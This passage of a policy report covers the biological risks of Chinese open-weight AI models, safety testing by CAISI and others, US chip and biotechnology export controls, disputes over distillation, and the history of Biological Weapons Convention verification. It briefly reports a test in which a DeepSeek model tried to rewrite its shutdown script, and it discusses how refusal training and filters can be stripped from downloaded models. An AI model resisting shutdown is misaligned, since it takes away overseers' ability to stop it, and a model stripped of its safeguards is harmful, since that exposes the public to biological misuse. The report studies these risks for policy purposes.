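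DeepSeek's ethics committee has at least seven members, the minimum under China's 2023 rules on research ethics. Liu (2026) reports in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, that the members come from DeepSeek's management, safety, legal, product and other teams, and that the company invites outside experts when it sees a need. Liu doubts whether voluntary promises like these will hold when safety conflicts with commercial interests, a doubt that also applies to Anthropic's thresholds.

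DeepSeek's red-line categories draw on a framework by the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute, and Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation. A red line marks a risk serious enough to stop development or release, while a yellow line gives early warning. In 2025 the laboratory tested recent frontier models in seven areas. No model crossed a red line, but the laboratory could not rule out that most had crossed the yellow line in biology and chemistry.

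Chinese developers have published less about their own models. In a September 2025 *Nature* paper, DeepSeek rated the safety of its R1 model as moderate without external filters, about the same as an OpenAI model from the previous year, and higher with filters. It also acknowledged that users could retrain the public version and weaken its protections. CAISI noted that Z.ai published no results on safeguards for GLM-5.2. Official Chinese tests concentrate on subjects other than biology. According to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, the 2026 safety tests from CAICT, a research institute under the industry ministry, have five categories, ranging from coding models to smartphones, and none covers biology.

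### Outside tests of Chinese models

Most outside testers of Chinese models have an interest in the result. In February 2025 Dario Amodei said that DeepSeek's model had done worse than any other in Anthropic's test of whether models reveal rare information useful for biological weapons, though he did not think it was dangerous yet. He gave no detailed results. Anthropic competes with DeepSeek and has campaigned for controls on chip sales to China.

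CAISI publishes its methods, but it also has a mandate to assess Chinese models as competitors. It found that GLM-5.2 answered more sensitive biological questions than American models, but it ran the American models with the filters that protect their public versions and ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers without filters. The results fairly represent what someone gets by downloading GLM-5.2, but they do not show how Z.ai's own service would respond, or which company did better at training its model to refuse. CAISI also left GLM-5.2's refusal training in place, so the results understate how easily a skilled user could misuse the model. Published methods for getting around the refusals helped little and often made the answers less detailed.

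A test by SaferAI, a French non-profit that campaigns for stricter risk management, produced a worse result. GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's dual-use biology tasks and performed them only a few months behind leading American models, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. The refusal rates in the two tests are hard to compare because many dual-use tasks look like ordinary research. The lag is more informative because it suggests that the general gap of a few months applies to biology too.

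Some developers are much more cautious than others. The American biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, which helped create the Virology Capabilities Test, gave 52 open and closed models from ten developers a set of biological requests they ought to refuse. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* reports that refusal rates differed by more than 90 percentage points. None of these tests measured uplift.

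### Why published weights weaken national safeguards

A company that runs a closed model can filter conversations, monitor an account over several weeks and close the account. Someone who downloads a model's weights avoids these controls and faces only its refusal training, which is easy to remove. The Counterfactual's *Uncensorable, Unmonitorable, Uncontrollable* adds that a user can also retrain the model on specialised data, which may make it more capable in the areas that worry biosecurity experts. The developer of a downloaded model would never see the kind of activity that Anthropic reported in September.

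According to *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI*, Concordia AI found in November 2026 that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its shutdown script in 40 percent of trials without the provider's safeguards and 12 percent with them. The test did not concern biology, but it gives some idea of how much such safeguards matter.

Published weights also cross borders. Even if Britain required every company operating there to filter biological questions, a user in Leeds could still download a model from a public website and run it without a filter. No government can stop non-state actors from getting a model that anyone may download, which is also a problem for the SI Dialogue. In May 2026, Bessent said the dialogue's purpose was to "make sure non-state actors don't get a hold of these models", according to Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation*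 (2026).

The size of the best models gives some protection. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and the hardware to run such a model at full capacity can cost millions of dollars (Webster, 2026, *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*). A Z.ai engineer similarly told Cheung and Wang (2026, *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*) that publishing weights changes little because most people lack the computing power to use them at a scale that would threaten China's security. That is more reassuring about large cyber campaigns than about biology, where an attacker might need only a few hundred good answers. Many companies also host open models and charge by use, so a customer need not own the hardware. A hosting company could add its own filters, but a customer could look for one without them.

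### What might still help

The most promising safeguard is to keep dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model learns less that a user could extract. In August 2025 researchers from AISI and EleutherAI, a non-profit that builds open models, reported training language models on data filtered to remove material about biological threats. The filtering did not worsen the models' performance on other subjects. The models also resisted retraining on up to 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of threat-related text, far more than earlier safeguards had withstood. But they could still use dangerous information supplied in a question. They were also small. Kimi K3 has about 400 times as many parameters, and a larger model might work out more of what its developers left out.

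Filtering seems weaker in specialised design tools. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* describes a case in which someone with no expertise in biology used a coding agent to retrain an open genetic model, effectively removing the protection filtering had given it. A likely reason for the difference is that genetic data is easy to find and already in a form the model can learn from, whereas practical laboratory advice is more scattered.

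Developers can also test how dangerous a determined user could make an open-weight model. Before OpenAI published its gpt-oss models in August 2025, it retrained the larger one to be as dangerous as possible in biology. That version still fell short of the company's "high" risk level and was only slightly better at biology than existing open models. DeepSeek's planned test is less demanding if it only removes the filters around a model, as the published accounts suggest, because an attacker would also remove the model's refusals. Both kinds of test help a company decide whether to publish the weights, but they don't make the weights safer.

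Delaying the release of a model's weights gives outsiders time to test it. The eleven days between Kimi K3's launch and the upload of its weights were enough for AISI and CAISI's preliminary cyber tests, but a laboratory trial like the one in Boston takes months. A company could offer a new model online for three months before releasing the weights, watch how people tried to misuse it and let vetted biologists examine it, but by then a competitor might have published something better. The Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the binary* argues for options between fully open and fully closed release. One option would be to give the weights to universities and hospitals under contract, though a single leak would defeat the restriction. There is little public evidence on how well delay or restricted sharing works against biological misuse.

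### Why companies publish and Beijing lets them

Chinese developers have strong commercial reasons to publish weights. One is a shortage of chips, which American export controls have made worse. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, told investors in May 2026 that China has only 5 percent as much computing power as the United States, according to Cheung and Wang. Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions for Kimi K3 within three days because it could not meet demand, Scientific American reports. With the weights public, other companies can run the model for customers that Moonshot can't serve.

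Fame and trust are also reasons to release open models. Li Zixuan, a product director at Z.ai, said the company changed its mind about closed models after R1 made DeepSeek famous. Li also said that Z.ai had to release open models to enter the American market at all, because Americans would not accept a Chinese company's online service. Cheung and Wang add that open models benefit the state, because Chinese chipmakers can tune their products to public models, and banks, ministries and the armed forces can run the models offline on secret data without depending on a supplier who might cut them off.

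Not every Chinese developer needs to release its models openly. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, keeps its Doubao models closed. Alibaba released the strongest version of Qwen 3.6 only as an online service, but it resumed publishing its top models with Qwen 3.8 and now seeks a share of the revenue when others host them. Both companies have large computing businesses and millions of existing customers. A start-up that held back a model for safety would have much less other business to rely on, and its users could download a rival's model the same day. In the race model, G for such a start-up is close to its whole foreign business.

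American companies publish weights as well. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* recounts that many Chinese laboratories began by building on Llama, from the American company Meta. OpenAI has gpt-oss, the chipmaker Nvidia has launched Nemotron 3.5, and Thinking Machines, founded by OpenAI's former technology chief, has released its first open model. The United States has no law against publishing weights. Once released, American open models carry the same risks as Chinese ones. But the leading American companies keep their strongest models closed, while several Chinese companies publish theirs, so Chinese releases currently do more to determine what anyone can download.

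Beijing could stop these releases but has chosen not to. Webster argues that officials have not yet seen a risk large enough to outweigh the benefits, and that they may expect advance warning because the Americans, who are about six months ahead, will encounter any problems first. He thinks a demonstration that AI could help make a new pathogen might change their minds, though they could respond with filtering and refusal training instead of a ban. Advance warning would depend on the Americans sharing what they find. Unexpected cyber security abilities tend to become public, as happened with Mythos, but a laboratory that found an unexpected biological ability would have good reasons to keep the details secret, and the incident channel has no agreed rules for passing them on.

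Some Chinese scholars want Beijing to act earlier. Huang Li has proposed barring publication of any weights that could help someone work out how to synthesise components of biological or chemical weapons. At a Supreme People's Court meeting in May 2026, Chen Bing of Nankai University suggested three levels of control, with registration for basic models, security reviews for frontier models, and little or no open release of models that bear on national security. The commerce ministry has discussed limits on the most advanced models with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. Cheung and Wang expect some tiered system to follow. Officials may care more about losing technology than about bioterrorism, but a review set up to protect technology could also cover bioterrorism. Jack Goldsmith of the University of Technology Sydney argues that Washington and Beijing both have an interest in cooperating on the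 biological risks of open models.

### China's offer to other countries

Open models are also central to China's diplomacy. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang warned of an AI "monopoly" and proposed a world organisation to help prevent one, as Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China* reports. At the same time, China published a Global AI Governance Action Plan that promised to help poorer countries access and use AI. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed the agreement to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai, with the UN secretary-general present, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). Asia Times (2026) reports AI partnerships with 28 nations, probably the same group without China. The founders include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and South Africa, but not the United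 States or Britain.

China argues that most countries have had no say in rules made by a few rich ones and cannot afford the technology. Xi Jinping told the Shanghai conference that China would help developing countries build their own abilities and "prevent creating new historical injustice in AI". Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) reports plans for about 5,000 training places. Xiao (2026), of Tsinghua University, writes in *Inflection Point in an Era of Distrust* that the American-led approach to AI is widely seen in China as an exclusive club that uses talk of security to hide an aim of containing China. China is already delivering part of what it offers. Singapore's national AI programme built a recent model on Alibaba's Qwen, and a government that runs such a model on its own computers does not have to send its data to California or Beijing.

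Western analysts doubt that the offer is so generous. Chatham House observes that the "human control" Xi wants over AI means, in China, control by Communist Party bodies. Cheung and Wang quote Zhang Huibin, a Chinese law professor but not a government spokesman, who expects countries that adopt Chinese models to accept the standards that come with them. He calls this "using technology to carry rules". American companies and officials hope their own exports will have much the same effect. Bessent said in May that the United States would put its values into AI practice and "roll those out to the world".

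WAICO has little to offer for biosecurity so far. In its official account of the agreement, China promises "beneficial, safe and fair" development but does not mention weapons, model tests or incident reports. The organisation could still be useful, since many of its members will run Chinese open models and will need to know if one turns out to be dangerous. China could use it to send them a warning, a fixed version and advice on filters without needing American consent.

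Stricter limits on weights would be harder for China to explain. Chatham House notes that restricting foreign downloads would make Chinese models less attractive, and the governments that joined WAICO might feel that China was going back on its promise. China could answer that a model able to help terrorists is different from one that helps farmers and doctors. This argument would convince more of those governments if American developers of open models had to meet the same limits.

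## American restrictions on chips, models and biotechnology

The United States can limit the chips Chinese companies use to train and run AI models, but it cannot stop those companies from publishing model weights. American controls on biotechnology have more varied aims. A few are meant to prevent biological weapons, while others concern genetic data, medicine supply or forced labour. Chip and biotechnology controls both affect what American and Chinese officials are willing to tell each other about biological risk.

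### How the chip controls work

Since October 2022 the US Commerce Department has required a licence to export the most advanced AI chips, and much of the machinery for making them, to China. It also claims authority over many chips made abroad, because their manufacturers use American software and equipment. A factory in Taiwan may therefore need a US licence to sell a chip to a company in Shanghai.

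The rules rate chips by total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of operations a chip performs each second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100 performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is roughly 15,800, which is above the main licence threshold of 4,800.

Washington has also loosened the controls at times. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved applications to export some chips to China, including Nvidia's H200, from a presumption of refusal to case-by-case review.

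### Renting chips in other countries

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that could not buy advanced chips could rent them in a country such as Malaysia. The Commerce Department had held since 2009 that providing computing power over the internet was not an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, closes much of that gap. Exporters now need a licence if they know that advanced chips will go to a data centre anywhere in the world that provides a "significant volume" of computing to Chinese companies or their foreign subsidiaries. The rule also covers companies from Macau and from other countries under an American arms embargo. Data centres that already provide such a service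 have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence or risk losing future supplies. Systems that recommend products or videos are exempt.

"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP (total processing performance), whether in one data centre or several linked ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That is about 760 H100s. DeepSeek reported training its V3 model in 2024 on 2,048 chips with the same TPP rating as the H100. Training it on 760 would have taken about five months instead of two. A Chinese company can therefore still rent enough computing abroad to train a model like V3, but a 2026 frontier model needs far more.

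The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where American officials see a high risk of diversion to China. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter files reports. The rule is interim, and the public can comment on it until 19 January 2027. In early December Congress was considering stricter chip controls in its annual defence bill.

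The Bureau of Industry and Security justifies the rule partly by the danger that advanced AI could help develop "more effective weapons of mass destruction". The threshold does little to prevent that in biology, where useful models can be small. Google DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, in about eleven days on hardware with roughly one percent of the computing power that the rule allows. A terrorist who only wants answers from an existing model needs even less computing power.

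The same rule abolished a licence requirement for exporting the weights of some advanced closed models. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) introduced the requirement in the last days of the Biden administration, and the Trump administration never enforced it. Companies already have commercial reasons to guard those weights, so the practical loss is probably small.

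No one yet knows how much the new rule will worsen China's chip shortage. The Business Times reported in November, citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses overseas access entirely. The shortage already encourages Chinese companies to publish their models' weights, so a rule that slows Chinese training could also make the resulting models harder to recall.

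### The dispute over distillation

A company short of chips can save computing power by distilling a rival's strong model, which means putting many questions to that model and training its own on the answers. Companies routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions, and the process can take surprisingly little data. In January 2025 DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples prepared with its R1 model to improve the reasoning of much smaller models from Alibaba and Meta.

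American developers' terms of service forbid competitors from training models on their models' outputs without permission, and the developers object when it happens. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax and about 150,000 to DeepSeek. OpenAI has made similar accusations against DeepSeek. In its *Nature* paper on R1, DeepSeek denied copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, but said its underlying model had learned from web pages that might contain text written by other models.

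Outsiders cannot examine Anthropic's account records, and the company benefits if Washington sees its competitors as thieves. The numbers are plausible, though. DeepSeek's results with 800,000 examples suggest that 16 million exchanges could noticeably improve a model that already works. They could not replace the model's initial training, which took 14.8 trillion tokens for DeepSeek's V3.

American companies have weak legal remedies. Copyright does not clearly protect text generated by a model, and contract claims are hard to pursue against a company in China. Developers mostly defend themselves by closing accounts, blocking Chinese users and hiding the details of a model's reasoning.

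Anthropic also argues that distillation spreads dangerous abilities without the safeguards that came with them. Filters do not carry over, because they run separately from the model. The argument is less convincing for specific knowledge about pathogens, because a developer cannot train on answers that Claude refused to give, though general skill in planning experiments would still carry over.

The defences against distillation also make safety research harder. A scientist in Beijing who wanted to test whether Claude refuses dangerous biological requests would need an account, which Anthropic does not allow in China, and would send Claude thousands of probing questions. To Anthropic's monitors, this activity would look a lot like distillation.

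### American controls on biology

The main American measures differ widely in purpose, and some will not take effect for years.

| Measure | Status in December 2026 | What it limits | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export controls on pathogens and production equipment | In force | Sales of listed microbes, toxins and machines | Preventing weapons |
| Export controls on advanced cell and protein analysis | Issued January 2025 as an interim rule | Sales of some laboratory instruments | Denying military uses and AI training data |
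| Justice Department data rule | In force since April 2025 | Transfers of Americans' genetic and health data | Preventing spying and other hostile uses |
| BIOSECURE provisions | Law since December 2025; purchasing ban likely in 2028 | Federal money for listed suppliers | Protecting data and supply chains |
| Treasury investment rule | Proposed October 2026 | American investment in Chinese biotechnology | Technological and industrial competition |
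| Import ban on BGI | In force since 29 October 2026 | Goods from BGI and two affiliates | Action against forced labour |

The oldest controls are the most directly related to biosecurity. The United States and Britain belong to the Australia Group, an informal group of more than 40 governments that agree on which pathogens and equipment to control. The equipment includes large fermenters and machines that dry microbes into fine powder. China is not a member but has controlled exports of similar items since 2002, so all three governments already accept that sellers should check who is buying such equipment.

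In January 2025 the Commerce Department imposed export controls on some advanced instruments for sorting cells and analysing proteins. It reasoned that these machines produce large amounts of high-quality data that could be used to train AI biological design tools. The controls may slow Chinese laboratories that cannot find another supplier, but they do not restrict data the laboratories already have or design tools that anyone can download.

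The Justice Department's data rule bans the sale of human genomic data from more than 100 Americans to buyers in China and several other countries, even with names removed. It exempts some research and drug approvals. The rule also excludes pathogen data found in human samples, so an American laboratory can still share the sequence of a new virus. The National Institutes of Health went further in April 2025 and cut off Chinese institutions from its restricted databases of human genetic and health data. The cutoff applies to civilian as well as military researchers, including scientists studying why some people become very ill with influenza.

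### BIOSECURE and the Chinese suppliers

Congress spent years debating the BIOSECURE Act before passing a version as section 851 of the annual defence act. Sidley's *BIOSECURE Act Included in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2025) explains that earlier drafts named five Chinese companies, whereas the final text sets out how officials should choose which companies to list. The White House budget office must publish the list of "biotechnology companies of concern" by 18 December 2026. Arnold & Porter's *The BIOSECURE Act Becomes Law in the United States* (2025) notes that a biotechnology company can qualify for the list by being on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies.

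Federal agencies will not be able to buy biotechnology equipment or services from listed companies, fund others to buy them, or hire contractors that use them to carry out federal contracts. A drug company could still use a listed supplier for unrelated work. According to Tiber Creek Group's *Fiscal Year 2026 NDAA* (2025), officials have 180 days after the list to issue guidance and another year to rewrite the purchasing rules. For companies on the Pentagon's list, the ban takes effect 60 days later, which will be August 2028 if each step takes the full time allowed. Latham & Watkins' *BIOSECURE Act Becomes Law Limiting Grants With Biotechnology Companies of Concern* lists exceptions for declared public health emergencies and for publicly available biological data, which leave some room for cooperation in an epidemic.

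WuXi AppTec, a Shanghai company that develops and makes drugs for others, shows how unsettled the listing process is. The Pentagon put it on the military list in June 2026, a judge blocked the decision in August, and the Pentagon removed the company in November. The official notice leaves open the possibility of listing it again (Zhang, 2026, *WuXi AppTec removed from US military company list after court order*). WuXi AppTec's revenue from American customers rose by 34 percent in 2025 (Yicai Global, 2026, *US DOD Removes WuXi AppTec From ‘Chinese Military Company’ List*), so the threat of BIOSECURE had evidently not driven them away. *Chinese pharmaceutical firms’ cost advantages trump Pentagon blacklist* (Zhang, 2026) cites analysts who expected such business to keep growing, but they were speaking before any ban applied.

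American officials accuse BGI Group, a large gene-sequencing company in Shenzhen, and two of its affiliates of links to forced labour in Xinjiang. They also say the companies supported genetic testing there that helps the authorities monitor ethnic minorities. Neither accusation concerns biological weapons. BGI denies using forced labour and says it has no access to Americans' genetic data (ABC News' *US bans imports from 3 Chinese biotech companies over forced labor allegations* (2026)).

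The Treasury's October proposal is mainly about industry. It would screen some investments in Chinese life sciences companies and ban others, according to *New scrutiny for China biotech deals* (Owens and Bettelheim, 2026). But it would not cover the licensing deals through which Western companies buy rights to Chinese drugs (Liu, *Treasury sweeps biotech into proposed COINS Act restrictions*, 2026). John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, welcomed the proposal as a step towards medicines "researched, developed, and made in America" (Select Committee on the CCP, *New Biotech Investment Rules Help Stop CCP Takeover of Medicine Supply Chains*, 2026).

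### China's limits on genetic data and its countermeasures

China restricted foreign access to genetic material well before the American data rule. Regulations in force since 2019 bar foreign organisations from collecting or storing Chinese people's genetic material in China, or taking it abroad themselves. They need a Chinese partner for research, and government approval before samples leave the country. A Chinese institution that shares the resulting data with foreigners must notify the authorities and give them a copy. Since 2023 some datasets, including genome sequences from more than 500 people, have also needed a security review.

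Officials in both countries fear that the other might use such data to build a weapon aimed at an ethnic group. China's Ministry of State Security warned of this in 2023. Allen's *Deterrence of Biotechnological Threats*, published by a Pentagon research centre in Hawaii, suggests that such a weapon may soon be feasible and cites Chinese military interest in it. Human populations share most of their genetic variation, which is good reason to doubt that such a weapon would work, but the fear alone is enough to justify restrictions on each side.

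China has also used biotechnology to retaliate. In March 2025, during a tariff dispute, it banned the American company Illumina from exporting gene sequencers to China, then eased the ban during the truce that November. Rare earths, the metals needed for magnets and much electronics, give China more leverage than biotechnology does. China suspended its newest controls on them as part of the truce.

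### Do the controls help or hinder cooperation on safety?

Chinese models trail American ones by months, which gives American companies some time to develop safeguards before a similar open-weight model appears. Supporters of the controls can point to this lag, but it is hard to measure how much of it the chip controls cause, because American companies also have more money.

Export controls can also give Washington something to trade. In 2020 the Commerce Department restricted exports to a Chinese police forensic institute over abuses in Xinjiang. Beijing complained that this hindered its work against fentanyl, a synthetic opioid that causes many American overdose deaths. In November 2023 Washington lifted the restriction and China resumed cooperation on drugs. In 2024 China began controlling three chemicals used to make fentanyl. This is the nearest precedent for a bargain over biological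 risk, but it also supports critics of the controls, because cooperation improved after Washington removed one.

So far there is no sign of a similar trade over AI. The Commerce Department reviews chip export licence applications case by case, so it could require a Chinese customer to test its models for biological risk before release. It has not announced such a requirement, and Beijing might see one as American regulation of Chinese laboratories.

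The harm to science from investigating researchers is better documented than the harm from export controls. Ruixue Jia and colleagues studied American life scientists after the National Institutes of Health began investigating undisclosed Chinese ties in 2018. Those who had worked with Chinese colleagues became less productive than similar scientists who had worked with people in other countries. The study does not show whether this affected biosecurity. But American virologists learn through joint research which laboratories in Wuhan or Harbin are careful, and officials have few other ways to find out.

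Controls also make questions about Chinese research look suspicious. Allen recommends keeping sensitive biological data from China, gathering more intelligence on Chinese military life sciences and pressing Beijing to be more open about its research. Each may be defensible, but a Chinese official who received all three together would probably see the request for openness as part of the intelligence gathering.

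The remote-access rule creates a similar problem for AI. Inspectors jointly monitoring frontier training would need to know who is using large numbers of chips, and where. A Chinese company that disclosed this to them could now give the US government evidence of a breach, and its supplier could lose access to American chips. The United States could promise in an agreement not to use such disclosures for enforcement, but Congress would dislike this and Chinese companies might not believe it.

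The biosecurity case is strongest for controls on pathogens and production equipment, because they restrict things an attacker needs and do little to hinder ordinary science. The chip controls provide some extra time. Broad limits on data and suppliers seem the hardest to justify on biosecurity grounds, whatever their value for privacy, human rights or American industry.

### What happened when controls met diplomacy

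American negotiators kept export controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment out of the September talks on AI, according to Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, although Beijing had consistently wanted to reopen the issue (Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). The two governments still agreed to the SI Dialogue and the incident channel that week.

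The remote-access rule became public on 16 November and took effect three days later, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. China's commerce ministry warned of countermeasures without specifying any (EconoTimes, *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule*, 2026). Xi still called for coordination on AI security. American officials had said the talks would focus on carrying out the previous year's trade agreement (Stan, *Xi pitches AI cooperation before the Shenzhen summit with Trump*, 2026).

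New controls have therefore not stopped the two governments from talking. It is harder to tell whether they have made the talks shallower, because neither side publishes what it declined to discuss. Analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) expect the latest curbs to test the relationship. Beijing has broken off security talks over other disputes, as in July 2024, when it suspended nuclear arms control talks because of American weapons sales to Taiwan.

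The US Treasury's role may also cause trouble. It leads the SI Dialogue and proposed the limits on biotechnology investment. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), it wrote the chip rule with the National Security Council. These roles put the Treasury in a good position to offer China a concession, but they mean that a Chinese official who answers its questions about a dangerous model is talking to the department that decides which Chinese companies to cut off.

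### Britain between the two

Britain follows American policy on chips partly because it has little choice. A British data centre that used American chips to serve a Chinese developer above the threshold would need an American licence. Britain also has its own controls, under which it applies the Australia Group's export control lists, can block foreign takeovers in synthetic biology, and vets Chinese researchers in sensitive subjects while exempting Americans.

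Britain has been more open about biological data. UK Biobank holds genetic and health information on 500,000 volunteers, and The Guardian reported in April 2025 that about one in five successful applications to use it came from China. Most researchers now analyse the data on UK Biobank's online platform instead of downloading it. British business is also closely tied to China. AstraZeneca, Britain's largest drug company, promised in January 2026 to invest $15 billion in China by 2030. The company must also follow American rules if it wants federal contracts.

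These ties could help British officials learn about Chinese research from scientists who still work with the people doing it. Washington could object if it thought sensitive American data might reach China through a British partner. London could reduce that risk by limiting joint projects with China to British and Chinese data and using harmless organisms in any shared laboratory work.

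## The Biological Weapons Convention and the dispute over verification

American limits on Chinese biotechnology and Chinese limits on genetic data stem partly from suspicion about the other country's laboratories. The Biological Weapons Convention, to which nearly every state belongs, ought to settle these suspicions, but it gives nobody the right to inspect a laboratory.

### What the convention bans

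Under Article I, members may never "develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire or retain" germs or toxins in types and quantities that have no protective or other peaceful justification. The ban also covers weapons designed to deliver them. Article II required members to destroy any such stocks or convert them to peaceful use.

The convention bans biological weapons by purpose, a rule lawyers call the general purpose criterion, and has no list of forbidden organisms. CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) points out that the ban therefore covers pathogens nobody has discovered yet, so a virus designed with AI as a weapon is already illegal. (CBW Events is the imprint of Richard Guthrie, an independent observer who has written daily reports on the convention's meetings since 2006.) But a flask of anthrax may be lawful in a vaccine laboratory and unlawful in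 a weapons laboratory, so an outsider has to work out why someone is keeping it. Article I also does not mention research. INSS's *Biotechnologies and the Treaty Gap*, from an American military research institute, argues that members could use the text to condemn a malicious product but not the earlier work that made it possible.

A member that suspects another of breaking the convention can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where the United States, Britain and China can each veto an investigation. Russia made the first such complaint in 2022, alleging that the United States was running military biological laboratories in Ukraine. Only China voted with Russia for an inquiry. The United States, Britain and France voted against, and the other ten members abstained. The UN secretary-general can separately investigate reports that someone has used a biological weapon,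 but not reports that a state is secretly making one.

The convention's support office in Geneva has about four permanent staff, while the organisation that enforces the chemical weapons ban has around 500. This difference dates back to the negotiations over the biological convention. Britain proposed a separate biological treaty in the late 1960s, and the United States gave up its own biological weapons in 1969. Both thought these weapons added little for a state with nuclear weapons, so cheating seemed a tolerable risk. The Soviet Union would not have accepted inspectors on its territory anyway.

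### Why a laboratory is harder to check than a uranium plant

Nuclear inspectors can weigh the material they monitor. They treat 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium as roughly enough for a bomb, and a state that wants to make that much needs a specialised plant and a supply of uranium that inspectors can check against the state's records.

The amount of bacteria inspectors find in a freezer means little, because a single bacterium that divides every half hour could in principle become a million in ten hours. A state could destroy its stock before inspectors arrived and grow it again after they left. The fermenters, filters and dryers in a weapons plant also look much like those in a vaccine or enzyme factory, and staff can clean them quickly.

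A germ production plant can be small. Around 2000 the Pentagon tested whether a team could set one up with commercially available equipment without attracting notice. The team built a plant in Nevada and used it to grow a harmless relative of the anthrax bacterium.

Commercial secrecy is another obstacle to verification. A drug company may have spent years developing a strain of bacteria and the conditions in which it grows best, and a visiting inspector could carry the strain away on a swab. AI gives companies more to protect, because their unpublished laboratory data may now be worth money for training biological design tools.

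*For Bioweapons Experts, Trump’s UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity* (Fluegel, 2025) reports that some specialists increasingly believe true verification may be impossible for these reasons. That may be too pessimistic about large programmes. A state that wants a military weapon must also test it, put it into munitions and train people to use it, all of which is harder to disguise as medical work.

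### How the Soviet Union cheated

The Soviet Union helped negotiate the convention and was one of the three governments that kept its official text. Within about two years of signing, it set up Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian drug and vaccine organisation that hid a weapons programme. The wider programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people.

In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American intelligence suspected the plant, but some respected Western scientists found the Soviet explanation plausible, and no other country had the right to inspect the plant. Western governments learned how big the Soviet biological weapons programme was only in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of its institutes, defected to Britain.

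In January 1991 British and American experts visited four of the sites. They saw equipment that made little sense for civilian work, but their hosts said it had a peaceful purpose. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992. Russia, Britain and the United States then agreed to visit one another's sites, but the arrangement broke down in the mid-1990s because Russia would not open its military laboratories.

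According to the U.S. State Department (2025), Russia absorbed the Soviet programme instead of dismantling it and still has an offensive programme. Russia denies this.

People on both sides of the verification debate cite this history. Sceptics point out that the experts visited the sites in 1991 and still could not get their Soviet hosts to admit to a weapons programme. Supporters reply that the visits convinced the experts that the programme existed, which gave their governments grounds to keep pressing Moscow. Both are right, but the experts knew which sites to visit largely because of a defector, and an inspectorate cannot rely on having one.

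### The protocol that failed in 2001

Members spent more than six years negotiating a protocol that would have added compliance checks to the convention. By 2001 the chairman's draft ran to about 200 pages. Governments would have had to declare their most relevant sites, such as biodefence laboratories, high-containment laboratories and vaccine plants. A new organisation would have visited randomly selected declared sites and investigated alleged violations.

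The American negotiator, Donald Mahley, rejected the draft on 25 July 2001 and said that further changes could not save it. He argued that it would not catch cheats, who could leave their weapons sites off the list or explain them away, and that visits would put American biodefence work and drug companies' secrets at risk. The US government also worried that some members would use the protocol to attack the Australia Group's export controls.

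Supporters answered that nobody had promised certain detection. A cheat would have had to lie in detail every year, keep the lies consistent, and worry that a visitor might notice something. This would have been expensive and made leaks more likely. To protect its secrets, the host would have had a good deal of control over what the team saw on a random visit. Britain had run practice inspections at its own drug plants in the 1990s and concluded that companies could protect their confidential information. The chemical industry had also accepted inspections since 1997.

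The reply about secrets seems convincing, but the reply about detection is weaker because Biopreparat kept up detailed lies for well over a decade. The American objections also conflict with each other. Letting hosts control what visitors see protects more secrets but also hides more violations, and a stricter protocol would have alarmed drug companies even more. Any new design will face the same trade-off between protecting secrets and detecting violations.

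Six weeks after Mahley's speech, The New York Times revealed the Nevada plant and other secret American projects, including one that had built a model of a Soviet germ bomb. Officials described the projects as defensive, and they may well have been, but the United States had not reported them to the convention's other members. Critics now had another explanation for US opposition to visits.

Competition with China had little to do with the American refusal, since China was then a minor competitor in biotechnology. China was also wary of intrusive visits during the talks, though it now presents itself as the protocol's defender.

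Later American governments did not revive the protocol. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Obama Bioweapons Strategy Skirts Verification Protocol* (2009) describes how the Obama administration looked for other ways to strengthen the convention. The U.S. government (2021) later said that a binding system would have to give "reasonable confidence" that other states were keeping their core promises, and that the earlier protocol would not have done so.

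### What the three governments declare

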